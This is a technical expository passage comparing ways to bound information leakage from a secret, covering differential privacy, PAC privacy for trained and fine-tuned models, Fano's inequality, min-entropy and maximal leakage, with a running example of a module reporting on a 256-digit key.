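A smaller δ doesn't restore a general bound. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, proves that a mechanism can satisfy approximate privacy with a δ that shrinks exponentially in n and still reveal almost the entire dataset. His construction, which he credits to discussions with Salil Vadhan, resembles an error-correcting code:

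1. For any small η, choose about 2^(n(1−η)) possible datasets of n binary entries, any two of which differ in at least η²n/8 places. The real dataset is one of these, chosen at random.
2. Define a report of 80n numbers, each of which changes by at most 1 when one entry changes, but which differ greatly between any two of the chosen datasets.
3. Add enough Gaussian noise to hide a change in one entry. The reports for different datasets are so far apart that a reader can still tell which one is nearest.

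The reader recovers the dataset almost every time, so the report carries at least n(1 − 2η) bits. With η = 0.05, that is 0.9n bits. De writes the privacy condition with 2^ε instead of e^ε, which only rescales ε.

The theorem concerns very large datasets. With the constants in De's proof, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, δ could be as small as one in a million only with more than 10¹⁵ records, so the theorem doesn't show that a module with 256 dependent digits leaks. The usual proof doesn't rule out a leak from that module either. When k records change at once, Cuff and Yu's formula for approximate privacy replaces δ by δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this exceeds 1 at 116 records, and because δ is an allowance on a probability, the guarantee then rules nothing out.

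De's result corrected a theorem in the 2010 conference version of *The limits of two-party differential privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues). The theorem claimed a bound proportional to n for approximate privacy under every distribution. The 2011 version withdraws the claim, describes a counterexample based on De's, and proves the bound only for independent records, then extends it to independent blocks.

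For fair, independent digits, a short argument gives a figure. Under approximate privacy, a reader who knows the other digits and starts with even odds can guess the remaining one correctly with a probability of at most

½ + ½ · (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the chance of guessing a digit correctly is at most 52.5%. The information leaked about a fair digit, in bits, is at most twice the amount by which this chance exceeds one half. Each digit therefore leaks at most 0.05 bits, and the whole secret at most 12.8 bits. This is consistent with De's theorem because the datasets in that theorem have highly dependent entries. An owner with an approximate guarantee needs to know that the records are independent before claiming this kind of bound. PAC privacy also relies on knowing the distribution of the secrets, and makes that knowledge part of the method.

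Cuff and Yu's condition has a similar weakness. Suppose the module splits its secret into two halves of 128 digits. It prints a blank in 99% of reports. In the other 1%, it prints the halves' common value if they are equal and "different" if they are not. A reader who knows one half learns at most whether the other is the same, so the conditional information is at most 0.01 bits for each half. If the halves are always equal but otherwise random, a reader with no prior knowledge learns 1.28 bits on average. Longer halves would leak more, but the limit for each half would stay at 0.01 bits. Under pure differential privacy, by contrast, changing two records at once can at most double ε.

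### Treating the whole secret as one record

The owner chooses what counts as a record, and a value of ε means little without that definition. If the whole secret is a single record, any two secrets are neighbours, so the guarantee applies directly to every pair. This is local differential privacy. With n = 1, the bounds for dependent and independent records coincide, and ε = 0.1 limits the flow to 0.005 nats, or 0.0072 bits, per report for any distribution of secrets. Over a year of hourly reports, the limit adds up to about 63 bits.

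By group privacy, a guarantee of ε for each digit implies a guarantee of kε for secrets that differ in k digits. For the whole 256-digit secret to have an ε of 0.1, each digit would need an ε of about 0.0004. If each digit has an ε of 0.1, the ε for the whole secret is 25.6, which allows a report to be more than a hundred billion times as likely under one secret as under another.

Local privacy, like a small channel capacity, limits useful information as well as secret information. Cuff and Yu call the same requirement for whole databases "free-lunch privacy", and point out that a report satisfying it can carry at most ε nats about anything in the database. A statistical office couldn't work under that limit, but a module that only has to send a rough status signal might.

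When the channel is known, converting from differential privacy can also give a looser bound than necessary. If the whole secret is treated as one record, the clipped eight-number report satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.5, which limits the information flow to 0.722 bits. This is about four times the 0.178 bits from the capacity calculation. Differential privacy is more useful when the computation is too complicated to write down its channel, but the designer can still limit the effect of each record.

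### Reconstructing records from trained models

Training a neural network is such a computation. The usual private method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each of many small steps, it draws a random batch of training examples and computes how each would change the network's parameters. It clips each change to a fixed maximum length, adds the clipped changes together, adds Gaussian noise and updates the network. The clipping and the noise limit each example's influence, so the designer doesn't need to understand the finished network.

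Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use this limit to bound how well anyone could reconstruct a training image. Their attacker sees the network's parameters after every step and knows every other training record and the distribution the records came from. They measure leakage by Cuff and Yu's conditional mutual information for one fixed distribution, I(x_i; all parameters | all other records). By the chain rule, this leakage is at most the sum of one KL divergence per step. Each divergence depends only on the share of examples in a batch and the strength of the noise, not on the size of the network. If each batch contains 2% of the examples on average and the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping length, then 100 steps leak less than 0.1 bits about any one record.

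Bourne and Allison then use rate–distortion theory to calculate the smallest average error possible with a given number of bits. For a single number with a Gaussian distribution, each bit can at best halve the typical error. Images are more complicated, so Bourne and Allison divide the image data into small blocks and use a separate sample to estimate how uncertain each block is before training. This estimate concerns only the data. The bound on leakage comes from the noise the designer added, not from a sample. They assume the full leakage applies to every block, which keeps the bound valid but causes much of its looseness.

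They report the bound as the ratio of the attacker's error to the error of guessing the average image without using the model. A value of 1 means that the attacker can do no better than that guess. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, a model trained with ε = 16 classified 96.1% of test images correctly, one percentage point less than a model trained without privacy. The bound guaranteed that the pixel error of any reconstruction would on average be at least 0.513 times that of the guess. For a measure closer to human perception, the figure was 0.588. At ε = 8, the pixel bound was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image collections they tested.

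ε describes nearly the worst output a mechanism could produce, while mutual information averages over outputs. An ε of 16 may therefore still limit the average leakage, even though e^16 is almost nine million. Two training schedules with the same ε and δ can also leak different amounts, and Bourne and Allison calculate the leakage directly from the schedule. They also ran a strong reconstruction attack on a simple model, and the attack's average error stayed above the bound.

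The errors for some individual images fell below the bound, which the theorem allows because it limits only the average error over the population. An unusual photograph could be much easier to reconstruct than the average suggests. Borja Balle and colleagues began another line of work in 2022, which other researchers extended from 2023 to 2026. It bounds the probability that an attacker gets within a chosen distance of the record. Bourne and Allison consider this kind of bound better suited to secrets where the harm comes from near-exact recovery. The module's key is such a secret, since a thief gains little from a key with half its digits wrong.

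Their proof also requires the training records to be independent. If a family contributes ten almost identical photos, an attacker who has nine of them can reconstruct the tenth with little help from the model. The model could also reveal what all ten have in common to an attacker who has none of them, even though the noise hides each photo's contribution.

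## When can simulation produce an upper bound?

Differential privacy and the capacity bound both set the noise for the worst case. The owner has to know the most that a change in the secret could move the report, which may be impossible to work out for a complicated program. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) replaces this analysis with simulation. The owner runs the program on many randomly drawn secrets, measures how much the outputs vary, and adds enough noise to hide the variation.

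"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. A process is PAC private if an observer who sees its output has at most a stated probability of achieving a stated goal, such as recovering the secret to within some error. This must hold even if the observer knows the program and the distribution of secrets and has unlimited computing power. Xiao and Devadas enforce this by keeping the mutual information between secret and output below a target.

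Samples alone can't prove an upper bound on information flow, because the outputs of a random lookup table can look like noise. But here the owner also controls the process, drawing the secrets from a known distribution, keeping every output within a fixed distance of zero, and adding Gaussian noise of known strength.

### Charging all the variation to the secret

Suppose that the program is deterministic, so each secret gives one list of d numbers. Let Σ_M be the covariance matrix of these lists, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, and let Σ_B be the covariance matrix of the noise. As the reference distribution, take a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the noisy output. The average divergence from it, and therefore an upper bound on the information flow, is

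½ ln det(I + Σ_M Σ_B⁻¹) nats,

where I is the identity matrix. If the numbers are uncorrelated, with variances λ_j before the noise and noise variances σ_j², this is simply ½ Σ ln(1 + λ_j/σ_j²).

The owner doesn't need to know whether the variation in the outputs reveals anything about the secret, because the formula assumes all of it does. A module that looks up its numbers in a random table gets the same noise as one that calculates them by a simple rule, if the numbers vary equally widely.

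Without noise, this approach gives no useful bound. Xiao and Devadas give the example of publishing the average of a random subset of a known pool. If every subset has a different average, the exact average identifies the subset, and a larger pool leaks more information.

Adding noise with variance √λ_j · (Σ_k √λ_k)/(2v) in each direction j keeps the bound at or below a target of v nats, because ln(1 + x) is at most x. Slightly weaker noise would also meet the target. Directions in which the output hardly varies need little noise.

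Suppose the module's report of eight numbers is clipped to a norm of 1, and that over random secrets the first number has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other seven have 0.01 each. To keep the flow below an eighth of a nat (0.18 bits), the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 to the first number and 0.08 to each of the others. This noise has a typical norm of 0.34. To get about the same limit from the capacity bound, the owner would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, which has a typical norm of 5.7.

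Xiao and Devadas found a larger saving on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, scaled between 0 and 1. They included each photograph in a sample with probability one half and published the sample's average. The secret was which photographs were in the sample. Noise with an expected norm of 0.28 kept the flow below 1 nat, while a worst-case calculation with zCDP required 17.7. Per pixel value, the noise is about 0.005 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, which is enough to obscure the average picture.

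### How many simulations are enough

The owner doesn't know the true covariance and has to estimate it. The main algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw m secrets independently from the assumed distribution and run the program on each.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of the outputs, its main directions and the variance along each.
3. Increase the variances by a safety margin.
4. If the large variances are clearly separated, fit the noise to each direction. If not, add equal noise in every direction, because the sample can't fix the directions reliably.

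The result is a bound with confidence 1 − γ, where γ limits the probability that unlucky draws made the noise too weak. The capacity bound has no such risk. The confidence statement depends on a limit on the norm of the outputs. If every output has a norm of at most 1, a group of secrets with a total probability of one in a million can add at most about 0.000004 to the variance, so missing them does little harm. Without a limit, such a rare group could account for most of the variance.

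Xiao and Devadas prove that enough runs achieve any desired confidence, but their theorem's formula for the number of runs contains an unspecified constant, and the number must grow with the number of outputs. In another example, they trained a small network with 24,790 parameters to read handwritten digits, and the noise needed for a 1-nat limit lowered its accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.5%. Accurately estimating the full covariance matrix would require far more than 24,790 training runs.

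A second algorithm gives an explicit number. The owner draws pairs of secrets and averages the squared distance between their two outputs. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, the average divergence between the outputs of a random pair is this average distance divided by 2σ², and the mutual information can't exceed it. If no output has a norm above r, the number of pairs needed is

m ≥ 8r⁴ ln(1/γ)/c²,

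where c is a margin added to the measured average. For the module, with c = 0.01 and γ equal to one in a million, about 1.1 million pairs are enough. The formula doesn't contain the number of possible secrets, so a 256-digit secret takes no more runs than a short one. The noise needs a standard deviation of 0.35 in each direction, which is more than the noise fitted to each direction but much less than the 2 from the capacity bound. For the CIFAR-10 average, this algorithm requires noise with a norm of 3.94.

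If a program uses random numbers, the owner can't assume that the randomness hides anything. The owner can treat the random seed as known to the reader, calculate the bound for each seed and average the results. There may be too many seeds for that, so the second algorithm runs the program on both secrets of each pair, using the same random sample of seeds, and compares the two sets of outputs.

### Adding up repeated reports

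If the owner fixes the computations in advance and draws fresh noise for each, the limits for successive reports add up. The reports are then independent once the secret is known, and so

I(S;Y₂|Y₁) = H(Y₂|Y₁) − H(Y₂|S) ≤ H(Y₂) − H(Y₂|S) = I(S;Y₂).

At an eighth of a nat per report, 24 reports leak at most 3 nats, or 4.3 bits. If the owner certifies each report separately, the probabilities of error also add up, to at most 24 in a million. The inequality shows that mutual information can be summed when computations share a secret, as long as their randomness is independent. If the reports share randomness, the sum can be too low, as in the example with the key and the flipped secret. Xiao and Devadas write that mutual information can't in general be summed when computations share a secret, even if their randomness is independent. The inequality contradicts this, but their own theorem, which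 adds up the limits from the second algorithm, is still correct.

Simulating several reports together can reduce the noise they need. Xiao and Devadas published two sets of averages from the hospital records of a random half of 100 patients, limiting the leakage from each set to half a nat. The noise added separately to each set had a combined norm of 7.32. Treating both sets as one output with a limit of 1 nat reduced this to 4.57.

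The sum can also fail if a reader chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose there are 128 possible secrets, and one request returns 0 for 126 of them, +1 for another and −1 for the last. The variance over all 128 secrets is only 1/64. But if earlier answers have already narrowed the possibilities to the two secrets that return +1 and −1, the variance is 1, and noise chosen for a variance of 1/64 is far too weak.

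Zhu and colleagues solved this problem for image classifiers by fitting the noise in each answer to what a perfectly rational reader would believe after seeing the earlier ones. To track those beliefs, the operator uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible secret after each answer. Each answer therefore meets its limit even for a reader who has all the earlier ones, and by the chain rule the total is at most the sum of the limits. But the operator has to calculate the answer for every possible secret each time, which is practical for 128 secrets but impossible for 2²⁵⁶.

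### How loose is the Gaussian bound?

The bound omits the divergence between the true distribution of noisy outputs and the Gaussian reference. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that this divergence equals the bound's slack and is zero only if the noisy output is Gaussian.

Suppose a single digit is sent as +1 or −1 with equal probability. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.16 bits, although one digit can't carry more than 1 bit and the true figure is about 0.91. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 0.5 bits and the true figure is 0.486. With a standard deviation of 10, both are about 0.0072 bits. So relying on the bound makes the owner add unnecessary noise mainly when the allowed flow is large.

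Zhang and Vorobeychik offer two corrections that estimate the slack, one of them using the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. A critic's score is a lower bound on the slack, so subtracting it from the Gaussian formula still leaves an upper bound on the flow, as long as the owner allows for sampling error.

They also propose a different measure, Residual-PAC privacy, which is essentially the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the release. To choose the noise, they set up a game in which a designer looks for the smallest noise that meets the target and an attacker tries to infer the secret. At the game's solution, the remaining uncertainty equals the target exactly, so the designer adds no more noise than needed. In their experiments, this gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness than the Gaussian method or differential privacy. But the solution assumes the best possible attacker.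 A weaker, trained attacker makes errors that cause the remaining uncertainty to look larger than it is, so the designer adds too little noise.

If the output is a single bit, the designer can avoid the slack by calculating the information exactly. Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZERO*, do this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on new data. They form 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of 1,000 records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and draw one subset as the secret. At each training step they pick a public random direction and test, for each subset, whether moving the model's parameters forwards or backwards along it reduces the error, which gives one bit per subset.

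If all the subsets that are still possible give the same answer, releasing it reveals nothing about which one is the secret and uses none of the information budget. If they disagree, the secret subset's bit passes through a noisy channel. The operator knows the odds of each answer, so a computer can calculate the information released as a one-dimensional integral and find how much Gaussian noise keeps it within the limit. Randomly flipping the bit works better than adding Gaussian noise, because training uses only the sign of the noisy number, while its magnitude also uses up part of the budget. With even odds and a limit of 0.029 bits, flipping gets the bit wrong 40% of the time, compared with 42% for Gaussian noise.

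### A language model with a secret training subset

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) apply PAC privacy to the text a model produces. Their pool contains 2,048 Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 collection and 16 planted test records. They again form 128 subsets, with each record in 64 of them. For each subset, they train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on top of the public model GPT-2-small. The secret is one subset drawn at random.

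For each token, the public model selects 200 candidates, and each of the 128 adapted models votes for one of them. If the vote is unanimous, the system releases that token without noise. Otherwise, it represents the secret model's vote as a list with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others, and adds Gaussian noise fitted to the disagreement. It then releases the token with the highest value among those that received votes, and updates the probabilities of the 128 subsets using Zhu and colleagues' method. Because there are only 128 possible secrets, the operator can calculate the covariance exactly, so this certificate has no γ.

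The noise calculation requires a definite vote from each adapted model. If the models sampled their tokens independently, they would often pick different tokens by chance, and the system would add unnecessary noise. So Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani give all 128 models the same public random numbers. Each model still samples from its own distribution, but models with similar distributions usually pick the same token.

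With a limit of 2⁻³² nats per token, the system correctly predicted 42.4% of next tokens in unseen articles, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model trained on the whole pool without protection. It therefore kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. Most of the loss came from training on half the pool, and only 0.37 percentage points came from the noise. With sampled tokens, the system kept 84% of the gain.

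A million tokens cost at most 10⁶ × 2⁻³² = 0.000233 nats. To turn this into a limit on guessing, consider a reader who tries to decide whether a particular article was in the secret subset. Without the text, the chance of being right is one half. Let p be the chance with the text. Now imagine giving the reader text from an unrelated run, so that the chance is again one half. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the odds of success in the two cases is at most the mutual information. Pinsker's inequality says that two distributions with a divergence of D nats differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability of any event. Therefore

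p ≤ ½ + √(0.000233/2) = 0.5108,

or 51.08%. This holds for every method of guessing, including one that uses all 128 adapted models.

For the CIFAR-10 average, the same formula bounds the chance of a correct guess by ½ + 0.71. This is above 1, so a 1-nat limit doesn't stop a reader from being certain about one particular photograph. The limit still protects the typical photograph. The photographs entered the sample independently, so the leaks about individual photographs add up to at most 1 nat. The average leak is therefore at most 1/60,000 of a nat, and the average chance of a correct guess is at most 50.3%.

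Because there were so few possible secrets, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could also estimate the actual flow, which equals ln 128 minus the average uncertainty remaining in the tracked probabilities. Over 100 sessions of 4,096 tokens at each of three limits, from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻²⁴ nats per token, the flow was about 17% of the charged amount. This estimate measures the flow through the internal noisy lists, so the released tokens may reveal even less. The flow is probably below the charge because the system charges the full amount for every token, while the models disagree on only about 17% of tokens. Ertan and colleagues avoid this kind of waste in fine-tuning by carrying the budget from unanimous steps over to later ones. Since the flow was estimated from a finite number of sessions, only the full charge counts as a certificate.

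Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their system with PMixED, which protects generated text with differential privacy. They set both systems to guarantee that an attacker could guess membership correctly at most 73% of the time. PAC privacy kept 98% of the gain its models achieved without noise, across the whole range from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and 3% or less at a million tokens. However, the small pool limited PMixED to 32 models, whereas its designers used 80, and differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee than PAC privacy.

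### If the assumed distribution is wrong

A PAC certificate applies only to secrets from the distribution used in the simulation. The module's owner can sample from that distribution as often as needed, because the owner generates the keys. But the module's report might hardly vary unless the secret begins with 40 zeros, and then encode the remaining digits as strongly as the clipping allows. Uniform secrets begin this way about once in a trillion, so a million simulated pairs would almost certainly miss this case. The certificate of 0.18 bits would still be correct, because such a rare event adds almost nothing to the average.

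If a faulty generator then produced only keys that begin with 40 zeros, the certificate would no longer apply. The clipping and the noise would still give a capacity bound of about 4 bits per report at a standard deviation of 0.35, which is 22 times the certified figure. The owner can therefore state both limits, one for uniform keys and unchanged software and the other for any keys and any software.

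The distribution is a more serious problem with personal data, because nobody can draw a second set of medical records or private messages from the same source. Both language-model projects create a distribution by choosing at random among subsets of a fixed pool. Their guarantee limits what a reader can learn about which subset was chosen, assuming the reader already knows the whole pool.

One version of PACZERO shows how little this can mean. At every step it releases the answer that most of the 128 subsets give, whatever the secret subset's answer is. The finished model therefore carries zero information about which subset was chosen, and nobody can guess a record's membership correctly more than 50% of the time. The model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of unprotected training in all 16 combinations of model, task and training method. But the secret subset plays no part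 in this training, which uses all 1,000 records. Unprotected training uses all 1,000 records too, so its model also carries zero information about a separately drawn subset, even if it can reproduce every record.

Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who doesn't already know the pool may learn about it from the model. They call this "distributional leakage", exclude it from the guarantee, and describe differential privacy as the stronger protection.

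The text generator has the same limitation. At 2⁻³² nats per token, the noise has a typical standard deviation of about 20,000, while the votes differ by only 1, so when the models disagree, the system in effect chooses at random among the tokens that received votes. Accuracy hardly changed between this limit and one 268 million times as loose, because all the models agree on most tokens. They also agree on whatever they all learned from the private pool, so the guarantee doesn't stop the system from printing a memorised passage.

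This kind of certificate suits a survey that draws its participants from a public register and is meant to hide who took part. A hospital whose entire archive is confidential would need either a distribution of possible archives to simulate from or a guarantee, such as differential privacy, that doesn't depend on such a distribution.

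## Does a small number of bits mean that little can be learned?

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when a rare report reveals the whole secret. Suppose each report independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the module's whole 256-bit secret, and is otherwise blank. The flow is 256/1,000 = 0.256 bits per report. A certificate of 0.256 bits would be correct, but over a year of hourly reports, the chance that the secret gets out is 99.98%.

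Another module prints all 256 digits every hour but flips each one with probability 0.4814. Each digit carries about 0.001 bits, so this flow is also 0.256 bits. The reader's best guess at the secret is the printed list, which is entirely correct with probability about 10⁻⁷³.

A reader who has learned an average of 0.256 bits about a 256-bit secret still lacks 255.744 bits on average. The reader's chance of guessing the secret is therefore about 2⁻²⁵⁵·⁷ if every report leaves the same number of equally likely secrets, but a certificate that only limits the average doesn't guarantee this.

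### From bits to a chance of error

Fano's inequality gives the chance that a certificate does guarantee. Let P_e be the probability that the reader's best guess is wrong, and let M be the number of possible secrets. Someone who knows the secret could describe it to the reader in two steps. Saying whether the best guess is right resolves at most h(P_e) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e. If the guess is wrong, M − 1 candidates remain, and naming the right one resolves at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Therefore

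H(S|Y) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1).

For the module's uniform secret, H(S|Y) is 256 − I(S;Y). Since h(P_e) is at most 1, the chance of a correct guess is at most

(I(S;Y) + 1)/256.

A flow of 0.256 bits gives a bound of 0.49%. Keeping the exact value of h(P_e) lowers this to 0.105%, very close to the 0.1% of the module that occasionally prints everything. So an owner who knows only that the flow is at most U bits can guarantee that the chance of total loss is at most roughly U/256. Guaranteeing a chance of at most one in a billion would require a U of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ bits.

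A pair of programs from Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, shows how little mutual information can reveal about this risk. For a secret of 256 digits, they work as follows:

- The all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if its last three digits are all 0, and otherwise prints the number 1.
- The partial program always prints the last 33 digits.

The all-or-nothing program leaks 32.169 bits and the partial program leaks 33, so the partial program is slightly worse by mutual information. But the all-or-nothing program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the partial program's output still has to guess 223 binary digits, with a 7 × 10⁻⁶⁸ chance of success. The simple form of Fano's inequality limits the chance of guessing the whole secret to 13.0% for the all-or-nothing program and 13.3% for the partial one. The first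 limit is close to the actual chance of one in eight, so Smith concludes that the inequality can't in general be strengthened much.

The calculation also depends on the secret being hard to guess before the module sends anything. If a faulty generator produces a key of 256 zeros half the time and a random key otherwise, the key has an entropy of 129 bits, but a reader who always guesses zeros is right half the time with no help from the module.

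### Measuring the guess directly

Smith proposed measuring leakage by the reader's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the report, the best guess succeeds with probability V(S) = max p(s). Afterwards, it succeeds with an average probability of

V(S|Y) = Σ_y max_s p(s) p(y|s).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [V(S|Y)/V(S)], so each bit doubles the chance of a correct guess. If the secret is uniform and the program uses no randomness, the leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The all-or-nothing program has 2²⁵³ + 1 outputs and so leaks 253 bits, while the partial program still leaks 33 bits.

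A reader may want something other than the secret itself, such as whether two of its digits are equal. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore define maximal leakage, which covers every discrete quantity U that the report could reveal through the secret. It is the largest possible value, over all such U, of the logarithm of the factor by which the report raises the chance of guessing U. They prove that

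L(S→Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_s p(y|s).

The upper bound takes one line. The chance of guessing U after the report is

Σ_y max_u Σ_s p(u,s) p(y|s) ≤ [Σ_y max_s p(y|s)] · max_u p(u),

and the last factor is the chance before the report. To show that some U reaches the bound, Issa and colleagues split each secret into equally likely pieces and let the reader guess the piece.

The formula depends on which secrets are possible, not on their probabilities. It stays the same if the reader can make several guesses or chooses what to guess after seeing the report. A reader who needs only an approximately correct answer also gains no more than the formula gives.

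The counting bound also holds for maximal leakage. Each of the M possible reports adds a probability of at most 1 to the sum, so the sum is at most M and the leakage is at most log₂ M. A one-byte report can therefore raise the chance of any correct guess by a factor of at most 256. The chance of guessing the whole secret is then at most 2⁻²⁴⁸, a far tighter bound than the 3.5% that Fano's inequality gives for a flow of 8 bits.

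Channel capacity, by contrast, is not an upper bound on maximal leakage. A circuit that flips a binary digit with probability 0.4 has a capacity of 0.0291 bits and a maximal leakage of log₂ 1.2 = 0.263 bits. The ratio of leakage to capacity grows without limit as the flip probability approaches one half, so no fixed multiple of mutual information is always an upper bound on maximal leakage. If Gaussian noise is added to a number that can be arbitrarily large, maximal leakage is infinite.

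Clipping makes the maximal leakage finite again. For the module's eight-number report, clipped to a norm of 1 and with a noise standard deviation of 2, the sum becomes an integral, over all outputs, of the highest density that any clipped report gives each output. The integral is 3.70, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 3.70 ≈ 1.89 bits, over ten times the capacity bound of 0.178 bits. The larger figure gives the stronger guarantee about the whole secret, because it limits the chance of guessing the secret to 3.70 × 2⁻²⁵⁶, while the capacity bound alone allows a chance of about 0.073%.

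| What the module sends | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing the whole secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole secret once in 1,000 reports | 0.256 | 246 | 0.001 |
| All digits, each flipped with probability 0.4814 | 0.256 | 13.5 | 10⁻⁷³ |
| Output of the all-or-nothing program | 32.17 | 253 | 0.125 |
| Output of the partial program | 33 | 33 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| Any single byte | at most 8 | at most 8 | at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
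| Eight clipped numbers with Gaussian noise | at most 0.178 | at most 1.89 | at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |

Limits on maximal leakage add up over reports with fresh noise. Over 24 hours, the clipped reports leak at most 45.3 bits, so the chance of guessing the secret stays below 10⁻⁶³. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, show that in systems with many connected parts, the total can be smaller than this kind of sum under certain conditions.

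Issa and colleagues also compare two ways of hiding the timing of network packets, which can reveal what someone is typing. A system can delay each packet by a random time, or hold packets and release them at fixed times. When the average delay under both methods equalled the average gap between packets, random delays leaked 2 nats per packet and fixed release times leaked 1.5. Longer waits can reduce the leakage from fixed release times to any level the designer chooses, but in their model random delays always leak more than 1 nat per packet. This result favours the gate that releases the module's report on the hour.

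Maximal leakage is no easier to certify from samples than mutual information is. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest secret, which is 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the module.

### Why one measure is not enough

Mutual information is sometimes more informative than min-entropy leakage. Suppose a reader may ask the module yes-or-no questions about a 256-bit secret. "Is the secret equal to g?" and "Is the secret at most g?" both have two possible answers, so each has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. But 256 well-chosen "at most" questions reveal the entire secret, while 256 "equal to" questions leave a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ of guessing it. Mutual information distinguishes the two after a single question, because an "at most" question can carry a full bit and an "equal to" question carries about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ bits.

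Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, distinguish Shannon entropy from min-entropy by the attacker each one assumes. Shannon entropy gives the average number of questions, to within one, that an attacker needs to find the secret by repeatedly asking whether it belongs to a chosen set. Min-entropy applies to an attacker who gets a single try at guessing the exact value.

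Min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are still averages over reports. If the answer to "Is the secret equal to g?" happens to be yes, the reader knows everything. To exclude such reports, an owner can limit the change in belief for every secret and every report separately. Hsu, Asoodeh and Calmon (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Watchdogs*, call a report ε-lift private if

−ε ≤ ln [p(s|y)/p(s)] ≤ ε for all s and y.

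This condition implies that mutual information and maximal leakage are both at most ε nats. Pure differential privacy guarantees the condition when the whole secret is treated as one record. With ε = 0.1, no report can make any secret more than 10.5% more likely than it was before. Gaussian noise can't provide this guarantee or pure differential privacy.

Hsu and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate these ratios and flag risky records before publication. They tested it on the criminal histories of 5,278 people in Florida, with race as the private attribute. The network is a critic trained on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, so its estimates can miss a dependence, and a record it doesn't flag isn't certified as low-risk.

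A limit on every ratio can also be stricter than the owner needs. Suppose, in an example adapted from Alvim and colleagues, that the module prints a random string of 256 binary digits that is never its own secret. The report rules out one candidate in 2²⁵⁶, which is harmless, but it reduces that candidate's probability to zero, which no finite ε allows.

### What the reader already knows

The secret flipped by a random key K is a one-time pad, as long as the module uses each key only once. If the key is treated as noise, I(S;Y) and maximal leakage are both zero, and the report satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0 because every secret produces every report with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Given the key, however, I(S;Y|K) is 256 bits.

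Side information doesn't always increase the flow. If K is related to the report only through the secret, then

I(S;Y|K) ≤ I(S;Y).

Someone who already knows the first eight digits of the secret is in this position. Issa and colleagues prove the same inequality for maximal leakage. The pad's key violates the condition because it affects the report directly.

The capacity bound still holds if the key is independent of the channel noise, and the counting bound holds for any key. If the module encrypts its secret with the pad, encodes the result in eight numbers, clips them and then adds the Gaussian noise, even the receiver with the key learns at most 0.178 bits per report. One byte of encrypted text gives the receiver at most 8 bits.

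Differential privacy still holds against a reader who knows the key if the noise behind ε is independent of everything that reader knows. A PAC certificate still holds if the simulation treats the key as public, as Xiao and Devadas do with random seeds. A bound on I(S;Y) that averages over the key does not hold against such a reader, and neither does an estimate from samples in which the key is hidden. Such a bound may still be what the owner wants for an eavesdropper who lacks the key, but it does not apply to the receiver or to a thief who has the key.

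Conditional mutual information also averages over the values of K, while a real reader has only one value. A PAC certificate for uniform secrets can be correct on average and still fail for a reader who has learned that this particular secret begins with 40 zeros. The capacity bound and the maximal leakage bound for the clipped report hold for that reader too, because neither depends on how likely each secret is.

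### What a bit is worth

Under a limit of 0.256 bits, a reader has at most a 0.105% chance of guessing the whole secret, but can do much better at guessing a single yes-or-no fact. If yes and no are equally likely, Fano's inequality becomes h(P_e) ≥ 1 − 0.256, and the reader can be right up to 78.9% of the time. A module that prints the answer as one binary digit, flipped with probability 0.211, reaches this limit. One full bit would be enough to reveal the answer with certainty. Leaking 0.256 bits about one digit of a random key would hardly matter, but it would matter a great deal if the digit recorded whether a company was about to be sold.

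When one answer is rare, settling the question takes even less information on average. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a certain disease, and a report always reveals whether the patient has it. The report carries only 0.00018 bits on average, because it nearly always confirms that the patient is healthy, as expected. Min-entropy leakage is even smaller, since a reader who guesses "healthy" without seeing the report is already right 99.999% of the time. But the report still identifies every patient who has the disease.

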